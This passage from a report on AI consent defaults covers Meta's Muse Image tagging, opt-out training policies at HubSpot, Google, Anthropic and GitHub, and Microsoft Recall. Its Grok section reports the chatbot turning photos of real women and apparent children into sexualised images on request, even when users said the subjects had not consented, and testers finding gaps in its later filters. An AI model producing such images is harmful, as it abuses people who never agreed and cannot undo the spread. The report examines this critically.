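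Meta could defend the difference in defaults by saying that the camera roll is private. It holds receipts, screenshots and pictures that nobody meant to share, and a phone app needs permission to read it. But if the default depended on how many people could see or use the results, the two defaults would be reversed, because only the phone's owner saw the collages, while Muse Image let strangers use an account holder's face.

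A likelier explanation is that the tagging feature needed other people to be included. A collage tool works for the first person who switches it on, but naming a friend in a prompt works only if the friend is included, and under an opt-in most names would have failed at first. Meta had recently seen low uptake of an optional feature. In March 2026 it announced that Instagram's direct messages would lose end-to-end encryption, which prevents even Meta from reading them, because "very few people were opting in". Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that the low uptake was predictable, since the feature was off by default and available only in some regions.

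Advertising may also have influenced the default for tagging. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Image Model Puts Instagram to Work* argues that Muse Image gives advertisers a personalisation tool built on billions of known users. Meta planned to offer them the model within weeks, but that doesn't show that advertising determined the default.

### What changed afterwards

By September 2026, the word "AI" had disappeared from Instagram's settings for reusing photos, according to Huard. But unless users opted out, others could still download their photos and reels and reuse their original audio in Meta AI, and Meta could still train its models on their public posts. The audio setting is the closest to the feature Meta withdrew, because a voice is part of a person's likeness. It has caused far less backlash, perhaps because nobody had to type a person's name to use it.

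Meta also had an opt-in system for likenesses by November 2026. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes the rules for the Meta AI app and for Vibes, its app for AI videos. People who want to appear take a photo of themselves in the app and can add a voice recording. They choose who may use their likeness: only themselves, followers they approve, everyone they follow back, or anyone on the apps. Another user can type @ and a username, much as in July, but it works only if the person named has given permission. Meta notifies people when someone uses their likeness, and they can delete the results, including drafts the other user never posted.

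These rules address most of the July complaints and closely resemble those for Sora's cameos. It is unclear whether Meta wrote them because of the backlash. Either way, the company was able to build a version with permission, notice and deletion, so in July it had a third option besides an opt-out and no feature.

American law changed less. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from someone who did not consent to them. That duty took effect on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before Muse Image launched. It would not help someone shown fully clothed in a fake advertisement. Branch called on Congress to require affirmative consent before companies use anyone's likeness in AI products, but as of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have done so.

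Engadget's reporter expected trouble over privacy law in Europe, but no regulator there seems to have ruled on the feature during the three days it existed or since. The law firm CMS, in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), advised companies to give notice before launching such features and to offer people a genuine choice. It also listed the use of public posts to train an image generator among the public's concerns. Tagging instead gave the model a particular person's photos as reference material for one picture, and removing the feature did not affect Meta's training on public posts.

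## Grok's image editing: harm to people who were not users

Six months before Meta let strangers make pictures of Instagram users, the social network X gave its users a similar power with much weaker safeguards. Elon Musk's AI company xAI owned X and made Grok, a chatbot available on the network. From late December 2025, users had Grok turn ordinary photos of real women and children into sexualised images. X changed its rules twice over the next two weeks, first on who could make such images and then on what Grok could make. Neither change let the people in the photos agree or refuse.

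### How many images Grok made

Users could reply to someone else's photo on X and ask Grok's account to edit it. The account then posted the result publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European research group, found that 95% of the requests it collected were replies to other people's posts. Grok complied with plain requests, so users did not have to trick it.

Requests rose through December, then jumped on the 31st, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They used two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They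 estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither team established whether the people pictured were real or had agreed, though the high share of replies to other people's posts suggests that few users were editing photos of themselves.

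A separate count supports the general scale of the estimate by Conger and colleagues, which averaged 200,000 images a day. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day, or roughly 160,000 a day.

The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on so few images, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from chance alone. Even the lower figure would mean more than 1,700 a day. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image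 meets the legal definition.

### From a paid feature to limits for everyone

X first responded by blaming users. On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what the company knew or planned.

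Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until the 9th to explain how it was protecting people in Britain. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. A British minister replied that this monetised abuse. AI Forensics made the same criticism, reporting that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, but subscribers could still make the same pictures of the same people.

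Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). On 14 January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into xAI, and X then announced limits for all users, including subscribers. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X would also block users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

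X had probably begun tightening its filters before the announcement. In the AI Forensics samples, about half the images from late December showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13 and 14 January the share was under 10%.

### What testers found afterwards

The new limits applied to Grok on X. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account was largely ignoring requests for bikini pictures but still made some other revealing images. They also found that Grok's separate app and website still allowed sexual content. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations from the separate service and found nudity or sexual activity in most of them. Some showed politicians or people who appeared to be minors, and the group passed these to the French authorities.

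In tests by Reuters, Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users stated that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

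These tests show that the filters had gaps, but they don't give a failure rate, and xAI has not published one. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users.

Other companies' image tools had avoided abuse on this scale. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests, that Google's Nano Banana prohibits sexually explicit content, and that abuse of both has been far less visible. Neither tool posts its pictures to a public feed, so outsiders would see less of any abuse, but the comparison still suggests that basic filters would have prevented much of what happened on X.

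### What British and American law covered

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services on which users share content with one another, including X. Such a service must assess the risk of illegal content, update the assessment before making a significant change, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse or child sexual abuse material, and remove it quickly. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that an AI image shared on the network counts as user content like any other. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to block the service.

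The Act was much weaker on making images than on sharing them. Ofcom said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, because the Act largely excludes chatbots that deal with one user at a time. For individual users, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already an offence, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February, after the worst of the surge.

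In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Its rule that platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a request came into force too late to help people pictured in January. The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so it probably excludes many of the swimwear pictures.

Even a fast removal rule requires the person pictured to find the image first. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the European Union's rules in *Targeted and Ignored*, after searching 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. About one in six women members appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it, a broad category that includes pages advertising an AI undressing tool beside a politician's portrait. The team found manipulated images online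 for eight members, all women. Few of the women affected could have known about these pages without a search like this one.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images stayed reachable by direct link after X had removed the posts.

### Outrage and legal threat

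Public anger and official pressure arrived within days of each other, so any exact estimate of how much each influenced X would be a guess. The details of X's limits suggest that legal risk influenced them more than public anger did. X restricted the feature to subscribers at about the time Ofcom's deadline expired, and it explicitly tied one of its two later measures to places where the images were illegal. The limits also applied to X, which was subject to British and European platform law, but not to the separate Grok service, which was mostly outside that law. *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (Duong, 2026) reports that later in January X rewrote its page on automated enforcement for Britain alone, adding references to the Online Safety Act.

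Anger alone had achieved little in the first week. X also had a commercial reason to hold out. Its head of product said on 6 January that engagement had just reached a record high, though he did not mention the images, and other news may have brought in some of that traffic. Meta, by contrast, dropped its tagging feature after three days of complaints, but that feature was a small part of its product.

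Outrage still mattered because it brought in the officials. Ofcom opened its case after "widespread reports", and the French investigation followed complaints from two members of parliament. X also applied its ban on editing real people into revealing clothing worldwide, which went further than the law required in at least some countries. Most likely, publicity made regulators act within days, and the prospect of fines and blocking then determined how far X would go.

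### Where the investigations stand

The threat of enforcement has so far had more effect than enforcement itself. By early December 2026, Ofcom, the European Commission and California had each been investigating for more than ten months, but none appears to have announced a finding or a fine over the images.

Ofcom welcomed X's January limits but continued its case, saying it still wanted to know what had gone wrong. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that in February Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok, using accounts and devices run by its own researchers. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that in October it narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. It set aside the duties specific to children after X fixed a flaw in its age checks that had no direct link to the Grok reports. At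 that point Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which it must do before imposing any fine. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI in February.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission has fined X €120 million, but Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the fine was for breaching transparency rules. The American government is backing Musk's attempt to overturn the fine.

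Bonta ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing the images. A month later, he said that xAI had deflected responsibility and still allowed paying subscribers to make some sexualised content, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX in November, Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. SpaceX is a defendant because it is now the parent company. Clubic reports that SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

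X responded much sooner to the countries that blocked Grok. Malaysia restored access in late January and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after X promised safeguards.

### Why these images call for a ban

Grok's sexual images were already opt-in for users. Nobody received one without asking, and xAI's image generator had a "spicy" mode for people who wanted adult content. After 9 January, users of Grok's account on X also had to pay. These were all choices by the person making the image, and the woman in the photo had no part in them and might never have used Grok. Requiring users to accept a warning or pass an identity check would deter some casual users and make others easier to trace, but it still would not require her consent. Vetting users would have the same flaw, even though gated access makes sense for some dangerous models.

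Consent would have to come from the person pictured, as it did with Sora's cameos. That works reasonably well for joke videos, but sexual images are harder. Children cannot consent to them, and relying on the user's word that an adult has agreed means relying on the person with the most reason to lie. Grok did not reliably refuse even users who admitted there was no consent. Mistakes are also very hard to reverse once other people have copies. For a general chatbot, the better rule is to refuse to make sexualised images of identifiable real people, whoever asks.

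This rule blocks some adults who want sexual images of themselves, and filters will sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a swimwear shop's catalogue. But those people can go elsewhere, and wrongly refusing a request does far less damage than making an image that should have been refused.

The European Union amended its AI Act to ban such systems, with effect from 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or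 7% of worldwide turnover. The second condition fits Grok closely, since plain requests were enough to produce the images. But many of January's pictures showed people in swimwear or underwear, and the ban's wording may not cover those.

Enforcement will also be uneven. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. A ban may do more on a large platform, because regulators can fine its revenue and its public feed can spread an image to millions. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the lower estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised pictures of women in about five hours, though videos and still images are not directly comparable.

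## Training on users' data: which defaults were reversed and which held

No setting could have kept the women in Grok's pictures out of them. But a company that wants to train on what people type into its chatbot or search box can ask them, because it also runs their accounts. Between August 2025 and July 2026, four companies put customers' data to new uses without asking first, or asked with "yes" already selected. HubSpot withdrew its change within days, and Google gave up part of its change after about five months. Anthropic kept its new rule, and GitHub appears to have done the same.

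| Company | Default before | New default | Notice | Main objection or response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HubSpot, July 2026 | No sharing of contact data between customers | Sharing on for customers who use certain tools | Email and forum post, five weeks before the feature's launch | Data could reach competitors, and many would miss the opt-out | Withdrawn after four days |
| Google, summer 2026 | No training on search history | Training on unless the user gave up saved history | Email with no mention of AI in the subject line | Refusing cost people their history | History and training separated, but training apparently still opt-out |
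| Anthropic, August 2025 | No training on consumer chats unless the user agreed | Training switch preset to on | Email and pop-up, six weeks to answer | Five-year storage and the design of the pop-up | Kept |
| GitHub, April 2026 | No training on Copilot users' data | Training on for individual plans | 30 days | A university restricted personal plans | Apparently kept |

### HubSpot's shared contact list

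HubSpot sells software that companies use to keep records of the people they sell to, known as customer relationship management (CRM) software. On 1 July 2026 it changed its terms to prepare for Contact Discovery, a feature due on 4 August that would help sales teams find new people to approach. HubSpot planned to build the list of people for this feature partly from its customers' records. According to PPC Land's *HubSpot kills Contact Discovery terms after customer backlash* (2026), the list would include names, job titles, employers, work email addresses and signals about whether an address still received mail, but not notes, deals or call recordings. Customers who took part would get more accurate contact details in return.

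HubSpot's plan included every customer that used its enrichment tools, which fill gaps in contact records, unless they opted out. Withdrawing involved three separate settings, according to CXM's *HubSpot's Controversial New Customer Data Sharing Deal Didn't Survive the Week* (2026). Martin writes in *HubSpot Backtracks After AI Data Sharing Controversy* that customers had to stop using the enrichment features to stay out.

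CX Today's *We Made a Mistake* traces most of the anger to fears that contacts customers had worked to collect could end up with direct competitors, and that many customers would never notice the opt-out. On LinkedIn, the sales executive Saarika Chotai called the change another reason to boycott HubSpot, and the company's founder, Dharmesh Shah, replied that she was right. On 5 July Duncan Lennox, HubSpot's product and technology chief, announced that the company would drop the new terms and promised that any future enrichment feature built on customers' data would be "fully and transparently opt-in".

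HubSpot could retreat easily because the feature was still a month from launch. It dropped the sharing of contacts between customers but kept its separate rule on AI training, so it retreated less than its apology suggests. That rule lets HubSpot train models on a customer's data unless the customer changes a setting, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of companies' terms.

In late August ConductAtlas recorded new wording that lets HubSpot use data from its website tracking code to develop commercial datasets, with an option to switch off part of the sharing. This is hard to reconcile with July's promise of opt-in, although the wording may describe something HubSpot already did. In both cases the people in the data, such as a buyer whose work email is in a supplier's records, had no say, and an opt-in for HubSpot's customers would not have given them one.

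Salesforce, a larger CRM company, had a similar dispute earlier in 2026 over a default it had not changed. According to Martin, customers previously had to contact support to reach one of its AI data settings. When Salesforce made the setting visible, customers found it already on, and many took this for a data grab, although some had been included for years. Because the disclosure set off the dispute, other companies have a reason to keep their defaults hard to find.

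### Google's search history

In the summer of 2026, Google announced by email that it would begin training AI models on people's saved activity in Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News, according to Smalley (2026) in *Google to stop blocking search history*. Many recipients missed the email, whose subject line did not mention AI. Euronews (2026) reports that the saved data could include uploaded images, files and recordings, but that Google excluded its Photos service.

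The setting was on for everyone except people who had already turned off Web & App Activity, Google's older master control, according to Tom's Guide's *Google wants to train its AI on your search history*. Even after someone deleted their history, Google could keep an anonymised copy in its training systems for up to four years.

Google let users refuse training only if they turned off saved history altogether. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that this history lets people return to earlier searches and get personalised recommendations. Someone who kept the setting on might therefore have been happy to train Google's models, or might have objected but still needed their earlier searches. Google could not have told these two groups apart from its own figures.

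The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Consumer Federation of America objected to the burden this placed on consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Adds Opt-Out of AI Training on Future Search Activity* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. In late August a class-action law firm said it was investigating whether Google had trained on people's media without their clear agreement. Law firms often announce such investigations to find clients, and no lawsuit seems to have followed by the end of November.

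On 30 November Google announced a setting that would let people keep their history while opting out of training. It gave no reason. Smalley points out that Google named only Search, Maps and Shopping in the announcement, which leaves it unclear whether the setting covers the other four services. The setting applies to future activity, and Google did not say what would happen to the history it had already collected.

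Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) presents the control as a way to "opt out of AI training", so people who do nothing will probably still be included. The company ended the penalty for refusing but seems to have kept the default. This helps people who know about the setting, since refusing will now take only a visit to a settings page. Most people who missed the summer email will miss this announcement too.

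### Anthropic's consent screen

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its chatbot, Claude, on consumers' conversations unless they sent feedback or had agreed to it. On 28 August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users of the Free, Pro and Max plans would choose whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms.

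Existing users saw a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude". Users who did not want Anthropic to train on their chats had to turn the switch off, as MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) explains. A screenshot in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* shows a large black "Accept" button, a small switch that was already on, and a faint "Not now". By pressing "Accept", users accepted the new terms, which they had to do to keep using Claude, and also agreed to training unless they had first turned the switch off.

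Users who clicked "Not now" could postpone the choice only until a deadline, which Anthropic first set for 28 September and then moved to 8 October. After that, Anthropic said, anyone who had not answered would lose access to Claude until they did, although The Decoder wrote that anyone who did not opt out in time would be allowing training. This was close to requiring an active choice, but the switch was preset to allow training, so someone in a hurry could agree without reading anything. New users saw the same preset switch when they signed up, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*.

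Anthropic said that training on the chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would improve later models at coding, analysis and reasoning. Both reasons are plausible, but they would apply equally to chats from volunteers, so the preset switch only increased the number of chats.

Anthropic raised its retention period from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training on their data, and kept it at 30 days for everyone else. It said the longer period would support model development and safety work. Users can delete a conversation to keep it out of future training, or turn the training setting off later.

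According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the setting off keeps stored chats out of future training runs but doesn't remove them from models already trained or runs already under way. A user who pressed "Accept" without reading could therefore change the setting a month later and still have some chats in a model permanently. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may also use it for safety purposes whatever the user chose, under conditions set out in *Is my data used for model training?*

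Some Reddit users said the five-year period was making them reconsider Anthropic, EMARKETER reported. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* called the move a "quiet change", which seems unfair because Anthropic sent an email, published an announcement and showed every user a pop-up. The Decoder made a stronger complaint about the design, noting that a pre-ticked box does not count as valid consent under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Whether that makes the design unlawful depends on whether Anthropic relies on consent in Europe. The law offers other grounds, and according to Wheeler, the new policy also appealed to "legitimate interest".

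The protest did not change the policy. Anthropic's log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, records no retreat from either the training choice or the five-year period up to July 2026. Two things probably helped the policy survive. Users could refuse with one switch and keep every feature, so those who cared most could protect themselves without a campaign. They also had few better alternatives. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

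### GitHub's Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft company, hosts software projects and sells Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Until 2026 it did not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings*. On 25 March GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Users who had already switched off data collection for product improvement remained opted out. Other users on those plans were included by default, even though they had previously had no training to opt out of.

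The data include what users type, the suggestions they accept or change, the code around the cursor, file names and the structure of the project. GitHub said it would not train on private projects "at rest", meaning code merely stored on its servers. But Copilot reads private code while its owner is working on it, and GitHub may train on that code unless the user has opted out. Someone who saw only the statement about code at rest could reasonably think GitHub would not train on private code at all.

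GitHub pointed out that it had already trained models on data from Microsoft employees, and that users then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. This is decent evidence that such data improve the product, but it does little to show that GitHub needed an opt-out to collect enough of them. GitHub also said that the approach matched "established industry practices". That was true by then, and each company that adopts an opt-out makes it easier for the next one to call it normal.

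GitHub appears to have kept the policy, though the evidence is only that it has announced no retreat. Much of the response was practical. heise online's *Only with opt-out* told readers they could object, and noted that students and teachers with free Pro accounts were exempt. Washington State University barred its people from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they turned training off and got written approval first (WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*). The university had good reason to step in, because the programmer controls the setting but the code may belong to an employer or a client. GitHub excludes projects owned by enterprise customers, but a freelancer's client may not be an enterprise customer.

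### What the main chatbots do now

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations by default. Its *What if I want to keep my history on* says this applies to the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that users can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data Controls and keep their history. Opting out covers only new conversations. Claude, as described above, asks each user to choose, but the switch allowing training was preset to on in the versions that reviewers saw in 2025.

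Before Google changed Gemini's policy in November 2026, a setting called Keep Activity was on by default for adults with personal accounts, and Google trained on their chats while it was on. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) takes this from Google's help pages as they stood on 8 November. According to the same pages, Google stored chats for up to 72 hours when the setting was off. Google then separated history from training, and did the same for Search two weeks later.

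McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reports that both settings are off by default under the new system. If so, Google has moved its chatbot from opt-out to opt-in, the opposite direction from Anthropic and GitHub. McNeal does not say whether this applies to adults who already had Keep Activity on or only to new accounts, a difference that would matter a great deal. But Google will now store chats for about two months when history is off, roughly twenty times as long as before, so people who refuse everything get more protection from training but less from storage.

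Other services offer less choice. On X, a single setting, on by default, lets the company train Grok on both a person's public posts and their conversations with it. The EFF says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that users should always be able to opt out of training, but some services still don't let them.

### Why business customers get the opposite default

Every chatbot company discussed here treats business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its developer service unless the customer opts in (OpenAI). Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial plans, and GitHub's did not apply to Copilot Business or Enterprise. By default, Google does not train Gemini on data from accounts that a business manages through Google Workspace, according to BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training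 On Your Personal Chats*.

Businesses have stronger reasons than consumers to insist that their data not be used for training. Their chats may contain trade secrets or their own customers' personal details, which they have often promised in contracts to protect, and their lawyers and buyers read the terms before anyone signs. The law also treats the relationship differently. Anthropic describes itself as a "data processor" for some commercial work, which under European law means it handles the data on the customer's instructions. Using the data for its own purposes would be hard to reconcile with that role.

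Bargaining power explains the difference better than price does. People who pay for ChatGPT Pro or Claude Max get the consumer default, while GitHub exempted students and teachers who pay nothing. A company that objects can take thousands of accounts elsewhere, while a consumer can cancel only one subscription. AI companies evidently can run a large business on opt-in terms when their customers demand it.

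But business customers don't always get good defaults. HubSpot and Salesforce both included their business customers in AI data settings unless they opted out. Moving years of sales records to another supplier is slow and expensive, so these customers can't threaten to leave as credibly as chatbot subscribers can. Advertisers on Meta's platforms have even less choice. PPC Land reports that in June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled its advertising account in an AI image tool, which had deformed a bicycle in an Instagram ad that ran for about a week.

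Small customers sometimes get a default reversed when a company's business depends on their trust. Optery, a service that removes people's personal details from the web, began sending user data to OpenAI by default. 404 Media's *Privacy Service Optery Faces Backlash After Plan to Send OpenAI User Data* reports that a privacy forum withdrew its recommendation, and that Optery then made the transfer opt-in. Few general consumer products depend so heavily on approval from people who care about privacy.

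It is also possible that consumers mind less than their advocates do. In a Usercentrics survey of 11,000 people in seven countries, about one in four said they had cancelled, switched or spent less because of how a company used their data for AI. But Usercentrics sells tools for managing consent, and people often report their own past behaviour inaccurately. A better measure would be the share of Claude or Copilot users who turned training off when told about it, which neither Anthropic nor GitHub appears to have published.

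### Meta's training on public posts in Europe

European regulators and courts have tested opt-outs for AI training more directly than those elsewhere. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. If the basis is consent, people must opt in. If it is "legitimate interest", the company can use an opt-out, but it must let people object and show that their rights do not outweigh its interest.

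Meta relied on legitimate interest to train its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and offered users a form for objecting. A German court accepted this in a ruling that stood through 2025. According to PPC Land, it did so only after Meta agreed to cut the steps needed to object from eight clicks to three, simplify its forms and leave out the data of people under 18. The default held for adults, whose public posts Meta could still use unless they objected.

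It is unclear how much easier refusing became. In May 2026 the security company Surfshark found that objecting took eight actions each on Facebook and Instagram. It counted every click, switch and piece of information entered, so its figure may not be comparable with the court's three. Objecting took three to five actions on X, LinkedIn, Snapchat and Pinterest, and 19 on TikTok, where users had to pick a legal ground and write a justification. Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, offered no way to object. Eight of the ten platforms trained on users' content by default, and Discord was the only one that said it did not train on it at all.

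France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has taken a harder line on a related practice, finding that collecting personal data from across the web to train AI usually fails a test of what people could reasonably expect. The two positions are compatible because Meta has a relationship with Facebook users and can notify them, while a company that scrapes someone's old blog post has no relationship with the writer and no way to notify them. But the expectation test is also awkward for Meta, because Thorin Klosowski's point about old Instagram photos applies equally to old posts.

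Outside Europe, platforms often have no duty to honour a user's objection to AI training. Surfshark notes that users in the United States lack an equivalent law, so they can opt out only as long as the company lets them. Even where the law guarantees an opt-out, shortening the opt-out form may not change much, since website owners rarely turn on an opt-out from AI training when they have to do it themselves.

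## Recall and Firefox: AI features built into existing software

People who dislike a chatbot's training policy can stop using it, but leaving is harder when a company adds AI to software they already depend on, such as an operating system or a web browser. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, which keeps a searchable record of what appears on a Windows PC. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default but made it opt-in 18 days later, before any customer had it. Mozilla described the AI features in its Firefox browser as optional, but its plans to add more caused so much anger in December 2025 that it promised a switch to turn them all off, which very few people then used.

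### Recall's first version

Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI to make the images searchable, so someone can find a spreadsheet they had open last Tuesday without remembering its name. Microsoft presented it on 20 May 2024 as a selling point of Copilot+ PCs, a new range of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. The screenshots stay on the PC, and Microsoft said it would not receive them.

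That dealt with the usual worry about companies collecting data, but anyone who broke into the PC would be able to read a record of almost everything its owner had done on it. Recall would have been on by default under the original plan, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is already backing down on its most controversial AI feature*.

Security researchers soon showed how exposed the record was. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that the first version kept its database unencrypted, where any program on the PC could open it. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* mentions passwords and financial information stored in unsecured text files. Alexander Hagenah, an executive at the Swiss stock exchange operator SIX, wrote a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, used off-the-shelf malware to steal it before Microsoft's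 antivirus software reacted. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows’ Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024) reports that British regulators were also taking an interest.

Microsoft changed the plan on 7 June. In its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), it promised that owners would choose during setup whether to turn on Recall, which would otherwise stay off. Owners would also have to enrol in Windows Hello, which signs people in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before searching. Microsoft added that it had encrypted the search index, which suggests the index had been readable until then.

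Six days later, Microsoft withdrew Recall from the general release planned for 18 June and limited it to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Recall was already opt-in by then, so the default cannot have been the only problem.

### What the delay fixed

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a substantial redesign. Recall now encrypts every screenshot, and a security chip in the PC protects the keys. Windows decrypts the images only inside an enclave, a sealed-off area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read, and only after the owner signs in with Windows Hello. Access expires after a while, and the owner must sign in again.

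Microsoft also reduced what Recall saves. A filter, on by default, is meant to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. Recall never saves private browsing in supported browsers, and users can exclude apps and websites, delete what it has saved, or remove the feature from Windows. An outside security firm reviewed the design and tried to break in.

On work computers, an employer's IT staff can block Recall but cannot turn it on for an employee, which rules out delegated consent.

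None of this gives a say to the other people whose messages appear on the screen. If a friend sends a private message to someone who uses Recall, a screenshot may preserve it. The user can exclude the messaging app, but the friend has no setting that would prevent the screenshot.

Windows Insiders began receiving the new version of Recall in November 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft enhanced Recall security, but will it be enough?*. Microsoft released it as an opt-in feature to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, 11 months after announcing Recall.

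### Recall in 2026

Recall's security is still disputed after the redesign. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* reports that The Register, a technology news site, tested the filter in August 2025 and found that it failed "in many cases". According to The BL:UF, the filter kept Recall from saving a bank's account numbers in that test but let it save the balance and deposit screens.

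In April 2026 Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. He found no fault with the encryption, but Recall has to decrypt screenshots to show them to the owner, and it passes them to a program outside the enclave. Hagenah's tool takes them from that program once the owner has signed in. It needs no administrator rights, according to the tool's web page, quoted in GeekWire (2026).

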